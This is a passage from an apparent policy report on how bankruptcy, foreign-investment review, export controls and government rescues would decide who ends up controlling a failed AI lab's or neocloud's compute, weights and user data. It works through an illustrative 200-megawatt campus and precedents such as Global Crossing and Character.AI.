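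If a cloud company had a license to run copies of a lab's model on its own servers, it could probably keep running them after a rival bought the lab, though it might not receive new versions or technical help. The protection may not cover a business that only sends questions to the model over the internet, because that business has bought a service. Whether a cloud company has a license or a service would depend on its contract with the lab.

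User data is harder to sell. If a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal information when it files for bankruptcy, section 363 allows a sale that departs from the policy only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court holds a hearing. In the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened over the sale of customers' genetic data. The court approved a sale to a nonprofit affiliated with 23andMe's founder. It held that state privacy laws still applied, and that the formal policy in force at filing counted, not years of statements on the company's website. A buyer that wanted a lab's chat logs as training data could face the same limits and might have to ask users for consent again.

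Whoever buys a bankrupt AI lab's assets cannot buy its staff. Bankruptcy could make employees' shares worthless, and the Bankruptcy Code restricts bonuses meant to keep executives from leaving. Rivals can hire the researchers they want. Google did something similar in 2024, when it hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its technology, while the rest of the company kept operating.

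### Builder.ai and Character.AI

Builder.ai sold software that it said AI helped to write. Its US parent entered Chapter 7 liquidation in June 2025. The case largely concerned allegations that the company had committed fraud and exaggerated its use of AI, including reports that human programmers had done much of the work, so it did little to settle how a court should treat valuable model weights. It does show why a buyer or lender needs technical experts to check that the assets exist, as *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, recommends.

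Character.AI had a product that people used, but it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The company had once been worth more than $1 billion, according to Futurism. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would continue under the new owner and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. According to TechSpot, 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats.

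User data was a central dispute in both the Character.AI and 23andMe cases, and it probably would be in a frontier lab's bankruptcy too. The same section of the Bankruptcy Code would apply, and a lab with hundreds of millions of users would attract at least as many objections. The exclusion of minors' data also shows that a buyer can take over a service without getting all of its users' data.

Character.AI's price is a poor guide to what a frontier lab would sell for. Character.AI had already lost its founders to Google, and its legal troubles would have put off many bidders. A frontier lab's weights could be worth far more, but they lose value as newer models appear, and a buyer needs large clusters to run them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already have such clusters, so they could use the weights sooner than a buyer that had to rent compute from them.

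Most of the existing legal analysis also covers companies unlike a frontier lab. Chafetz and colleagues discuss businesses that adapt a licensed model or pay for access to one, and they deliberately leave out companies that develop and provide their own. A frontier lab would have a clearer claim to its weights than those businesses, although licenses for its training data could still cause disputes. Unlike theirs, its largest creditors would be a few suppliers that also host its models, own its shares and sell competing models. No court has yet had to sort out a bankruptcy like that.

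## Check what governments can block, buy or rescue

Creditors can vote, bid and bargain over a bankrupt owner's compute, but a government can stop the winner from taking it. Governments review foreign buyers, license exports of advanced chips and can block mergers. A government can also keep the owner out of bankruptcy or buy the cluster itself.

### Reviews that apply when a lender takes over

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury chairs, reviews deals that would give a foreign buyer control of a US business. It can attach conditions or ask the president to block a deal, and the president can also undo one that has closed.

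A foreign fund can normally lend to a neocloud without a CFIUS review, even if it takes a lien on the company's chips or shares. CFIUS starts to treat the loan as a possible acquisition when a default makes the lender likely to take control. It then considers whether the lender has arranged for US citizens to run the business in the meantime. In 2018 Congress made clear that CFIUS can review a takeover through bankruptcy or default like any other.

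An exception for bank syndicates generally lets Crédit Agricole, MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui, which lend to CoreWeave alongside US banks, take part in a foreclosure without a review if they need the consent of most of the US lenders to act. A foreign fund that owned most of a loan would not qualify. US managers such as Apollo and Blackstone can usually take money from foreign pension plans and state funds as long as those investors have no say in decisions.

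| Check | When the lender takes over | When the lender sells to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Only if a foreign lender gains control | Only if the buyer is foreign |
| Export licence | No, if the chips stay in the US | Yes, if the chips go to a restricted country |
| US merger control | Exempts foreclosures and genuine debt workouts | Yes, above certain size thresholds |

A US private credit fund that forecloses on a US cluster faces almost no government check, but officials can block its later sale of the cluster. The merger exemption covers lenders acting in their ordinary business, so it might not cover a rival cloud company that bought distressed debt to take over the borrower.

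In the UK, a buyer of any nationality must get government approval before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure. A deal completed without approval is void. The law largely exempts the rights that administrators and creditors exercise during an insolvency, so if a UK neocloud failed, the government would decide whether to approve a sale once the administrator found a buyer.

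### Global Crossing

The best-known case of a security review reshaping a bankruptcy sale is that of Global Crossing, whose fiber-optic network linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries. The company filed for Chapter 11 in New York on January 28, 2002, with about $12.4 billion of debt. That day it announced that Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong conglomerate controlled by Li Ka-shing, and ST Telemedia, owned by the Singapore government's investment company, Temasek, had offered $750 million for a majority stake.

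Creditors wanted more, and the offer lapsed. But telecom networks kept losing value, and in August 2002 Global Crossing accepted $250 million from the same two companies for a 61.5 percent stake, to be split equally between them. Creditors would get the other 38.5 percent, plus roughly $500 million in cash and new notes.

CFIUS then reviewed the deal. US agencies used the network, and officials worried that Hutchison's ties to China could expose their communications. Hutchison offered to become a passive investor and place its shares with US trustees, but this wasn't enough, and it withdrew on April 30, 2003. ST Telemedia took over Hutchison's half, and the total price stayed at $250 million.

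Two US companies tried to use the delay to buy Global Crossing themselves. IDT offered about $255 million, and XO Communications, which the investor Carl Icahn controlled, made an offer reportedly worth more than $700 million. Global Crossing was already bound to the ST Telemedia agreement and kept to it. President Bush approved the deal on September 19, 2003, and the company left bankruptcy that December.

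To take ownership of Global Crossing, Singapore's ST Telemedia had to accept a security agreement with the US Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the FBI. The agreement gave the US government a say over the physical operation of the company's US network. Global Crossing had to run the network from inside the country, screen the people with access to it and keep certain records there. Directors who were US citizens approved by the government took charge of security matters.

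A delay as long as the 13 months between the August 2002 agreement and the president's approval would reduce the value of chips far more than that of fiber. On the illustrative campus, equipment worth $2.37 billion at the end of year two would lose about $0.9 billion in that time at a 35 percent annual decline. CFIUS now has statutory deadlines that add up to about four months at most, though parties can withdraw and refile to get more time. Even in four months, the equipment would lose about $0.3 billion. A seller might sensibly take a lower cash offer from a US buyer that could close in 30 days. The review can therefore favor US buyers even when CFIUS would have approved the foreign one.

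The government also had leverage over Global Crossing that it may lack over a cluster. The company needed the Federal Communications Commission's approval to transfer its licences, and a neocloud that rents data halls has no comparable licences.

CFIUS can also approve a foreign buyer after someone else takes the sensitive part of a business. In January 2013 it cleared Wanxiang, the Chinese company that later won the Fisker auction, to buy the bankrupt battery maker A123 for about $257 million, after a US company had bought A123's military business. A US provider could take over a cluster's government workloads in the same way, but a large cluster that a lab built to train one model would be hard to split.

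### Export licences for seized chips

Whether export law requires a licence depends on where chips are and who uses them. If the illustrative campus's chips stay in the US, a change of owner doesn't require an export licence, even if the new owner is foreign. A lender that wants to ship them to a buyer abroad may need one.

The Commerce Department tightened these rules on November 19, 2026. Exporters again need licences for the groups of countries that include China and the Gulf states, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the chips are for a company with a US headquarters or parent.

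That exemption could be lost after a default. Suppose a US neocloud runs 10,000 chips in Malaysia and a Japanese fund takes over the local subsidiary. The subsidiary would no longer have an American parent, so transferring the chips already there to a new user in Malaysia could need a licence, and so could the next delivery of chips. A US lender that took over the subsidiary would keep the exemption.

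The rule also restricts remote use. It covers overseas data centers that supply large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, according to the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed, or about 760 H100s. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online retailers.

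Morrison Foerster says the control covers later changes in how chips are used, even if the company holding them had no part in the original export. So a lender that seized a cluster in Southeast Asia and rented it to a Chinese company would need a licence. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's start, until mid-February 2027, to get one, and some might lose their main customer.

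The rule leaves a lender with chips abroad fewer potential buyers and tenants. That would matter most in a slump, when the lender would need every bidder it could find.

### What each kind of rescue does to control

A rescue keeps lenders from taking over, but its form determines how much control the government gets. Suppose the hyperscaler leaves the example campus in its first year, and the neocloud finds new customers who bring in $0.9 billion a year after rent, power and staff. The loan payments are $1.3 billion, so the neocloud is $0.4 billion short.

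| Rescue | What the government does | Who then chooses the workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Lends the neocloud $0.4 billion | The customers, within any limits in the loan |
| Guarantee | Promises to cover the chip fund's losses if it waits | The customers, until the government has to pay |
| Purchase commitment | Buys a quarter of the campus's capacity at the old price | Government agencies, for that quarter |
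| Equity stake | Buys new shares | Depends on the votes and vetoes attached |

Even a guarantee, which looks like the most hands-off choice, could leave the Treasury holding the lien on 100,000 chips if the neocloud failed anyway. A guarantor that pays a lender in full normally takes over the lender's claim.

A government that only wants compute may not need to rescue anyone. The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew from time to time, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders.

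General Motors is the clearest US example of a rescue that became ownership. The Treasury lent the carmaker about $50 billion in all. After GM filed for Chapter 11 on June 1, 2009, a Treasury-created company bought its good assets with a credit bid, which counted most of that debt toward the price. The sale closed in 40 days, and the Treasury owned about 61 percent of the new GM. It left decisions about cars to the managers, although it had already pushed out the chief executive.

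The Trump administration prefers smaller stakes and vetoes. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, counts 49 investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025, including a 10 percent stake in the chip maker Intel. The government also got veto rights over some decisions at U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. It could ask the buyer of a cluster for the same rights without investing any money.

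A cash rescue of a neocloud would be much larger than most of these deals. CoreWeave's parent alone owes or guarantees nearly $40 billion, more than all 49 investments together. The Federal Reserve couldn't easily help, because since 2010 the law has barred it from emergency lending designed for one failing company. It can open a program to a whole market, as it did for corporate bonds in 2020. That program mostly bought investment-grade debt, so a repeat would help Oracle and Meta much more than CoreWeave.

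### The dispute over a backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* that the government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips and data centers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the idea within days. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and argued that if one leading AI company failed, others would replace it.

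J.P. Morgan's analysts had been thinking along the same lines as Friar. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that they worked out how much of a $5 trillion AI buildout each part of the capital markets could pay for. That left $1.4 trillion uncovered, which they labeled as a need for "Alternative Capital/Government".

In the essay *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht divides the argument that OpenAI is too big to fail into three parts. The stock market depends heavily on AI, so a crash would hurt any president. OpenAI has signed deals with so many companies and foreign governments that they would lobby for it. And the US has a real interest in keeping its AI companies at the frontier. Sacks's answer addresses only the third part, and Leicht doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse without serious damage.

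He still thinks a bailout is unlikely. The government rescued carmakers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many voters in a politically important state, and it guaranteed loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, AI companies are unpopular, and a crash would make AI look less strategic. Others could also take over the data centers and hire the engineers fairly easily, whereas a closed car factory loses most of its value.

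This last objection matters most for control because, if another operator can run the clusters, the government can let the owner fail without the country losing the compute. But during the transition, a cluster without a customer or a power contract could sit idle for months while its chips lost value. That gives the government a reason to finance the bankruptcy instead of the company.

In 2026 the US government considered taking stakes in leading AI companies but did not promise to pay their debts. In June, Trump said it might take stakes and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Altman had suggested giving US sovereign funds 5 percent of each leading AI company. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should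 Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs want the government as a shareholder because it would then have a reason to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line in September, when he refused to make the government a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He was talking about legal responsibility for harm, so his refusal doesn't settle what the Treasury would do about unpaid loans.

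The strongest sign that the White House would step in came in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over his personal relationships and the share price fell. Trump pressed the board to take him back, after allies argued that Huang was "too big to fail" (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt 2026, *Too big to fail*). Osmonbekov reports that Trump also said he had told the board the administration wouldn't punish Nvidia over possible violations of export or securities law if it took Huang back. The board reinstated him within days.

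Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) reports that critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. No public money changed hands, so "bailout" overstates it. But the episode makes it harder to believe that the White House would do nothing while a large borrower's default dragged down the market. It may be more likely to use phone calls and lenient enforcement than loans, because it needs nobody's permission for the first two.

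In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue that a covert bailout is already under way, using law professor Cheryl Block's term for help that comes through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Their examples include a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision to exempt some data center bonds from key securitization rules. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer oppose the industry, and easier permits would help solvent developers too. The bond exemption is the better example because developers who can sell their debt more easily can refinance instead of defaulting, which keeps the present owners in control for longer.

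A direct rescue would probably need approval from Congress, where a new Democratic majority takes office in January 2027. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders says "Big Tech oligarchs", not taxpayers, should pay if AI companies fail. *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, the watchdog group where Gyauch-Lewis works, asks Democrats to commit now to ruling out public funds under any circumstances.

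Others expect the government to end up with the debt anyway. *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026) starts from a remark by Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, that the labs can only deal with their liabilities by asking the government to nationalize them. The paper extends this idea to data center loans and compares them with Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that the government took over in 2008. But investors lent to Fannie Mae at rates close to the government's own because they assumed it would be rescued. In November 2026, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded 16 to 18 percent, so their holders were not counting on a federal rescue.

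### Turning stranded data centers into a public cloud

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, opposes bailing out AI companies or their lenders and would rather have the government buy the clusters. After a crash, neoclouds and SPVs might have to sell data centers at very low prices, some in court-ordered auctions. Congress could let the national laboratories and state-run AI computing centers buy these data centers and offer the capacity as a public cloud, building on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers computing time.

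The original 2023 plan for that program proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Two years after the illustrative campus opens, its chips are worth about $2.4 billion at a 35 percent annual decline, and its building and power equipment cost $2.6 billion. Buying the campus for half that total would take about $2.5 billion, nearly the whole budget. The government would then pay about $105 million a year for electricity at full load, assuming $60 per megawatt-hour. Buying new equipment every five years would average more than $1.1 billion a year.

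The lenders could also refuse to sell that cheaply. The chip fund and the banks are owed about $4.5 billion to $4.8 billion, and if the government offers too little, they can credit bid, using the debt they are owed in place of cash. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to push prices up, and the risk is real because every extra dollar would go to the lenders he doesn't want to bail out.

Congress also seldom provides billions of dollars as fast as a bankruptcy sale can close, so the plan would work much better if Congress approved the money before a crash.

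Perhaps the best objection to buying clusters is that they are cheap to buy only when they are also cheap to rent. In a slump, the government could rent capacity for researchers at low prices and leave the aging chips to somebody else. Ramzanali mentions a proposal for companies to lease their spare compute to public systems, but he argues that relying entirely on renting would send public money to the largest cloud companies and strengthen their position. This is a good reason to own some compute, but it favors buying the building and its grid connection, which keep their value, over used chips.

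National laboratories know how to run large machines. Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has about 38,000 GPUs, compared with 100,000 on the illustrative campus. But Argonne National Laboratory partnered with Nvidia and Oracle on the 100,000-GPU system it announced in October 2025. A public cloud would probably start the same way, with engineers from the failed neocloud or a hyperscaler running the servers under contract. The government would choose the users, but a private company would control administrator access.

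### Nationalizing a failed lab

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders go further in their August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They propose splitting each failed lab in two. Its researchers would earn civil service salaries in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Its compute would become a utility, like public power or water, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no payout.

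Their premise now fits Anthropic poorly, because the company raised $81.3 billion from stock market investors three months later. It could still apply to OpenAI, which depends more on its next funding round, or to either company after a slump.

The plan has a gap on compute, because the labs don't own most of the clusters they use. A government that took over Anthropic would get a lease on chips that belong to the Apollo and Blackstone vehicle, and contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. To set up a utility, it would have to buy clusters from companies that hadn't failed, or keep paying Anthropic's bills. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, about a third of the $200 billion that, according to Schneier and Sanders, Congress spends on all research and development. The government could reject the contracts in bankruptcy, but the lab would then have nothing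 to run its models on.

Civil service pay would also drive away researchers whom Google or Meta could hire the next day, and the public could then lose much of what it had paid for. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave, but point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. Those labs are much smaller. The Swiss trained their open model Apertus on about 4,000 GPUs.

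Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that a government could use a lab to control people instead of serving them, and one thought private buyers would buy what was left. The first objection is harder to answer, because although Congress can write rules for a public lab, a president who can call Nvidia's board about its chief executive could also call the head of a federal agency.

A president couldn't simply seize a lab. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires fair payment for property the government takes. Taking control of a lab through bankruptcy would be cheaper, because the government would have to satisfy only the creditors.

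### State funds as buyers

Foreign governments may be able to provide money sooner than the US Congress. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, was one of the first investors in Stargate. In October 2025 it joined the asset manager BlackRock and others in a $40 billion deal to buy Aligned Data Centers, through a partnership that Temasek and Kuwait's state fund also support. GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, was a lead investor in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and MGX also invested.

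These funds don't rely on bank loans that could become unavailable in a slump, and they have rescued US companies before. In November 2007 Abu Dhabi's main state fund invested $7.5 billion in Citigroup, keeping its stake below 5 percent and taking no board seat. Temasek invested in Merrill Lynch a month later and eventually lost billions. If Gulf or Singaporean funds rescued a neocloud's parent on similar terms, the existing managers would stay in charge and a CFIUS review would be less likely.

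Buying the cluster outright would be slower. A state-controlled buyer usually has to notify CFIUS before it takes 25 percent or more of a US business that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The administration has promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries that keep their distance from China. A Gulf or Singaporean fund could probably get approval today, with conditions like those ST Telemedia accepted, but a Chinese fund almost certainly couldn't. A fund could avoid most of this by investing through a US manager and letting the manager run the cluster, but then it would get a share of the profits and no say over the workloads.

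A state fund might also buy the discounted debt. CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 loan bars competitors that the company has named from becoming lenders, but a pure investment fund might not be on that list. MGX would be easier to exclude than a pure investment fund because it has ties to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with its own cloud business.

A Gulf buyer would need export licences to move the chips home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The illustrative campus has nearly three times that number. A Gulf owner would do better to leave the chips where their power supply is and let its own companies use them over the internet. The November 2026 rule wouldn't prevent this, because it restricts remote use by Chinese companies of data centers outside the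 US. To limit who used the cluster, US officials would have to write the limit into the CFIUS conditions before the sale closed.

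## Identify the buyers and measure concentration afterwards

After a default, the cluster goes to whoever can pay for it and is allowed to own it. How many companies can pay depends on why the owner failed. If one neocloud made bad decisions while its competitors did well, several of them will want its chips. If the whole industry is short of money, the companies that could make the best use of the chips may be selling their own.

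### Why the natural buyers may be missing

Economists usually explain such sales with an argument from Shleifer and Vishny's *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992). Unlike a delivery van, which thousands of businesses could use, an airliner is worth most to another airline. A recession that bankrupts one airline has probably hurt the others too, and they may be unable to borrow. Antitrust rules may exclude the strongest of them. The airliner then goes to an outsider, who has to hire specialists to run it and bids low for fear of overpaying. As a result, a sound plane sells for less than it would be worth to a healthy airline.

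The discount also depends on how much the competitors owe. *Asset Redeployability, Liquidation Value, and Endogenous Capital Structure Heterogeneity* (Welch and colleagues, 2021) points out that when a whole industry has borrowed heavily, more companies want to sell the same assets at once and fewer can afford to buy them.

Neoclouds fit this description closely. Their chips have almost no use outside a data center, and other neoclouds have borrowed against the same kind of chips. The research firm GlobalData expects neoclouds without strong financial backing to merge or be bought, and warns that a slowdown could hit chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders at once (Gibson 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*).

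The hyperscalers are the main reason to doubt that AI chips would sell as cheaply as the theory suggests. Most of them earn their money from advertising, retail or software, so they could still bid after a neocloud slump, unless they had cut their own AI spending.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, thinks the slump among neoclouds has already begun. In October 2026 he wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, and that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation" (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). SpaceX could gain from that, since it has raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs and could buy the failed companies' clusters. Musk also overstated the case, since CoreWeave's December loan attracted plenty of buyers, although a contract with Meta backed the loan.

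### Who could bid

| Bidder | Money | Able to run the cluster | Own need for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip lenders | Need little new cash | No | None |
| Hyperscalers | Most of any group, but heavily committed | Yes | Large |
| AI labs | Varies widely | Partly | Largest |
| Chip makers | Large | Partly | Small |
| SpaceX | Large | Yes | Uncertain |
| Infrastructure funds | Large | No | None |

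Hyperscalers are the strongest bidders overall, but they already spend most of their operating profits on data centers and equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A hyperscaler short of power would rather fill its halls with new chips than two-year-old ones, so the old chips are much more attractive if they come with their own hall and grid connection.

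AI labs need the chips most, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. After its IPO, Anthropic had enough cash to buy a cluster. It could also rent one from a fund that bought it, as it does with the TPUs owned by the Apollo and Blackstone vehicle. Renting would take less cash, and Anthropic would still choose the workloads.

Nvidia has a strong interest in who buys, because cheap used chips would compete with its new ones. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) describes a program in which Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum revenue on its GPUs and takes a share of anything above it. Nvidia has made large commitments of this kind (The Information, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*). In August 2026 it also announced financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that are meant to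 raise more than $500 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* 2026).

Nvidia would probably rather finance a buyer than become one. Owning clusters would put it in competition with its largest customers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership estimates says the researchers know of no large fleet that Nvidia runs for itself. But Nvidia's financing could determine which neocloud survives and buys the others.

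SpaceX runs large Nvidia clusters and already rents out some of its capacity. Infrastructure funds, such as those Brookfield manages, have money for land, buildings and power, but they would want a tenant or an operator before buying chips.

### The auction on the illustrative campus

Suppose the neocloud on the illustrative 200-megawatt campus defaults at the end of year two because its hyperscaler customer has left. The chip fund is owed $2.69 billion, and the equipment would be worth about $2.37 billion if it had lost 35 percent of its value each year. The fund can credit bid its claim, but if it wins, it needs an operator and a customer.

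Suppose new customers would bring in $0.9 billion a year after rent, power and staff for three years, and the equipment would then sell for $0.65 billion. A bidder that keeps the machines running in the same hall gets that income from the start. The fund spends six months finding customers, pays about $0.1 billion in rent on the hall during that time, and then pays an operator $0.1 billion a year. A trader would move the equipment elsewhere, which takes six months and costs $0.2 billion.

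| Bidder | Plan | Return it requires | Value to the bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another hyperscaler | Run the cluster in place | 8% | $2.8 billion |
| A healthy neocloud | Run the cluster in place | 15% | $2.5 billion |
| The chip fund | Hire an operator, find customers | 12% | $1.9 billion |
| A trader | Move the equipment and resell it | None assumed | $1.7 billion |

The hyperscaler can repay the fund in full and still meet its target return. The neocloud can't, but the fund should still accept any cash offer above $1.9 billion. The fund could bid its whole $2.69 billion claim to push the price up, but if the neocloud dropped out, the fund would own a cluster worth $0.6 billion less to it than the neocloud's offer.

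If the hyperscaler and the neocloud can't raise money, the fund and the trader are the only bidders. The fund outbids the trader and keeps the cluster, which is worth $1.9 billion to the fund, about a third less than it was worth to the hyperscaler.

These values are sensitive to rents. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* suggests that the price of a GPU hour could fall by half or more over five years. If the cluster's income fell by about 13 percent a year after the first year, which would halve it in five years, the cluster's value to the hyperscaler would drop to about $2.6 billion. Its value to the fund, which could no longer expect full repayment, would drop to about $1.7 billion, no more than the trader could get by reselling the equipment. The hyperscaler and the neocloud would still value the cluster most.

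In *Two Tales of Debt*, Kermani and Ma (2020) used estimates from US Chapter 11 filings between 2000 and 2016 to compare selling a business in pieces with keeping it running. Sold piece by piece, the average public company's equipment, property, inventory and unpaid invoices would bring in about 23 percent of the book value of all its assets. Companies that were restructured as working businesses were worth 81 percent of the book value of their assets on average. The gap should be smaller for a neocloud, whose assets are mostly machines, because the companies in the study also had things like brands and goodwill that can't easily be sold separately.

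The former customer can also bid, and it could take over faster than anyone else because its software already runs on the cluster. A hyperscaler that leaves a contract might buy the cluster a few months later for less than it would have paid in rent. Lenders can reduce this risk by charging a large termination fee.

### Why the site can outlast the chips

In this example, the equipment is worth $0.65 billion by the end of year five. The building and power infrastructure cost $2.6 billion and could support several more generations of chips, although new racks might need different cooling. Whoever owns or leases the building then decides what equipment goes into it.

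Feeley argues that lenders should treat the site, rather than the chips, as their main security. He cites Berkeley Lab data showing that the median US power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from grid request to operation. That figure covers power plants and storage, so it is only a rough guide to how long a data center would wait for a grid connection. But a buyer's chips would lose most of their value if they sat idle for even two years.

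A site in Ward County, Texas, has already changed uses this way. Ionic Digital, formed from the bankruptcy of the crypto lender Celsius, mined bitcoin there until it retired the machines in late 2025. By then it had signed a ten-and-a-half-year lease with the neocloud Nscale for 234 megawatts, worth about $1.95 billion, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Nscale planned to install about 104,000 Nvidia GPUs and use them to serve Microsoft.

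This appears to be the site that Celsius got from Core Scientific in a settlement worth $45 million. Part of the rent presumably pays for new construction, so the rent and the settlement value aren't directly comparable. Still, the mining machines are gone, and the owner of the power connection has a tenant into the mid-2030s.

On the illustrative campus, the chip fund's lien doesn't cover the hall, so a buyer that wants control beyond year five also has to deal with the developer or its banks. A hyperscaler that bought both the chips and the building would have the compute now and the right to replace it later. A fund that bought only the chips would own equipment that loses value, housed in a building that belongs to someone else.

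### Who bought the fiber

Telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fiber-optic cable, and many of them went bankrupt after 2001. The first buyers were investors, foreign groups and the few telecom companies that could still raise money.

| Network | First buyer | Price | Later owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams Communications | Leucadia, a US investment company | $330 million for 44% | Level 3, 2005 |
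| Genuity | Level 3, a US fiber company | $137 million | Level 3 |
| Global Crossing | ST Telemedia, backed by Singapore's government | $250 million for 61.5% | Level 3, 2011 |
| Tyco's undersea network | VSNL, part of India's Tata group | $130 million | Tata |

Global Crossing had said its network cost more than $15 billion to build, according to Feeley. At the price ST Telemedia paid, all the shares were worth about $407 million. Including the $200 million of debt the company kept, the business was valued at about 4 percent of what the network cost to build. Tyco's network, which reportedly cost around $3 billion, sold for about the same fraction of its cost.

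A fire sale explains only part of the 96 percent discount. The builders had laid much more cable than anyone needed, and the price of carrying data had collapsed, so even a rich competitor would have paid far less than $15 billion. The small number of telecom companies bidding is better evidence of a fire sale. Level 3 could buy partly because outside investors, including Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, had put $500 million into it in July 2002.

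Ownership became more concentrated later. Level 3 bought the Williams network from Leucadia and then merged with Global Crossing, and CenturyLink bought Level 3 in 2017. Three of the four networks in the table ended up with one company, up to 15 years after the bankruptcies. A regulator who looked only at the first round of sales would have seen several new owners and little to worry about.

The first buyers could wait because fiber-optic cable lasts for decades. A fund that bought AI chips in a slump and waited five years for demand to return would have very little of value left to sell. Chips should therefore pass more quickly to companies that can use them right away, while powered sites could pass more slowly, as fiber did.

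### The Memphis lease

SpaceX let Anthropic use a frontier cluster without a default or a sale. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic said it would take more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI built before SpaceX acquired it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* 2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the cluster at the equivalent of 276,000 H100s and its capital cost at $12.9 billion.

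xAI had more compute than it was using. An internal memo put the utilization rate of its chips at 11 percent, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. The crypto news site LeoDex blames technical trouble in linking the GPUs (*SpaceX leases Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic after GPU latency issues*), but it is a weak source for that.

At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's payments would match the cluster's capital cost in less than 11 months, though they also cover part of Colossus 2, a newer cluster nearby. An owner collecting that much rent has no reason to sell. If demand were this strong, even a neocloud in trouble would probably rent out its cluster before trying to sell it, and would need a buyer only if its debt came due before it had collected enough rent.

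SpaceX still owns the chips and runs the site, and its lenders have the same claims as before. Anthropic gained only a contractual right to use the computing capacity, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The deal didn't need a bankruptcy court's approval, and it probably didn't need a merger filing either, because it is a service contract that is easy to cancel.

### Concentration by ownership

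Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed relative to an Nvidia H100. The hyperscaler estimates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The estimates for CoreWeave and xAI come from Epoch AI's methodology. Shares are relative to the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

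| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% | 8 |
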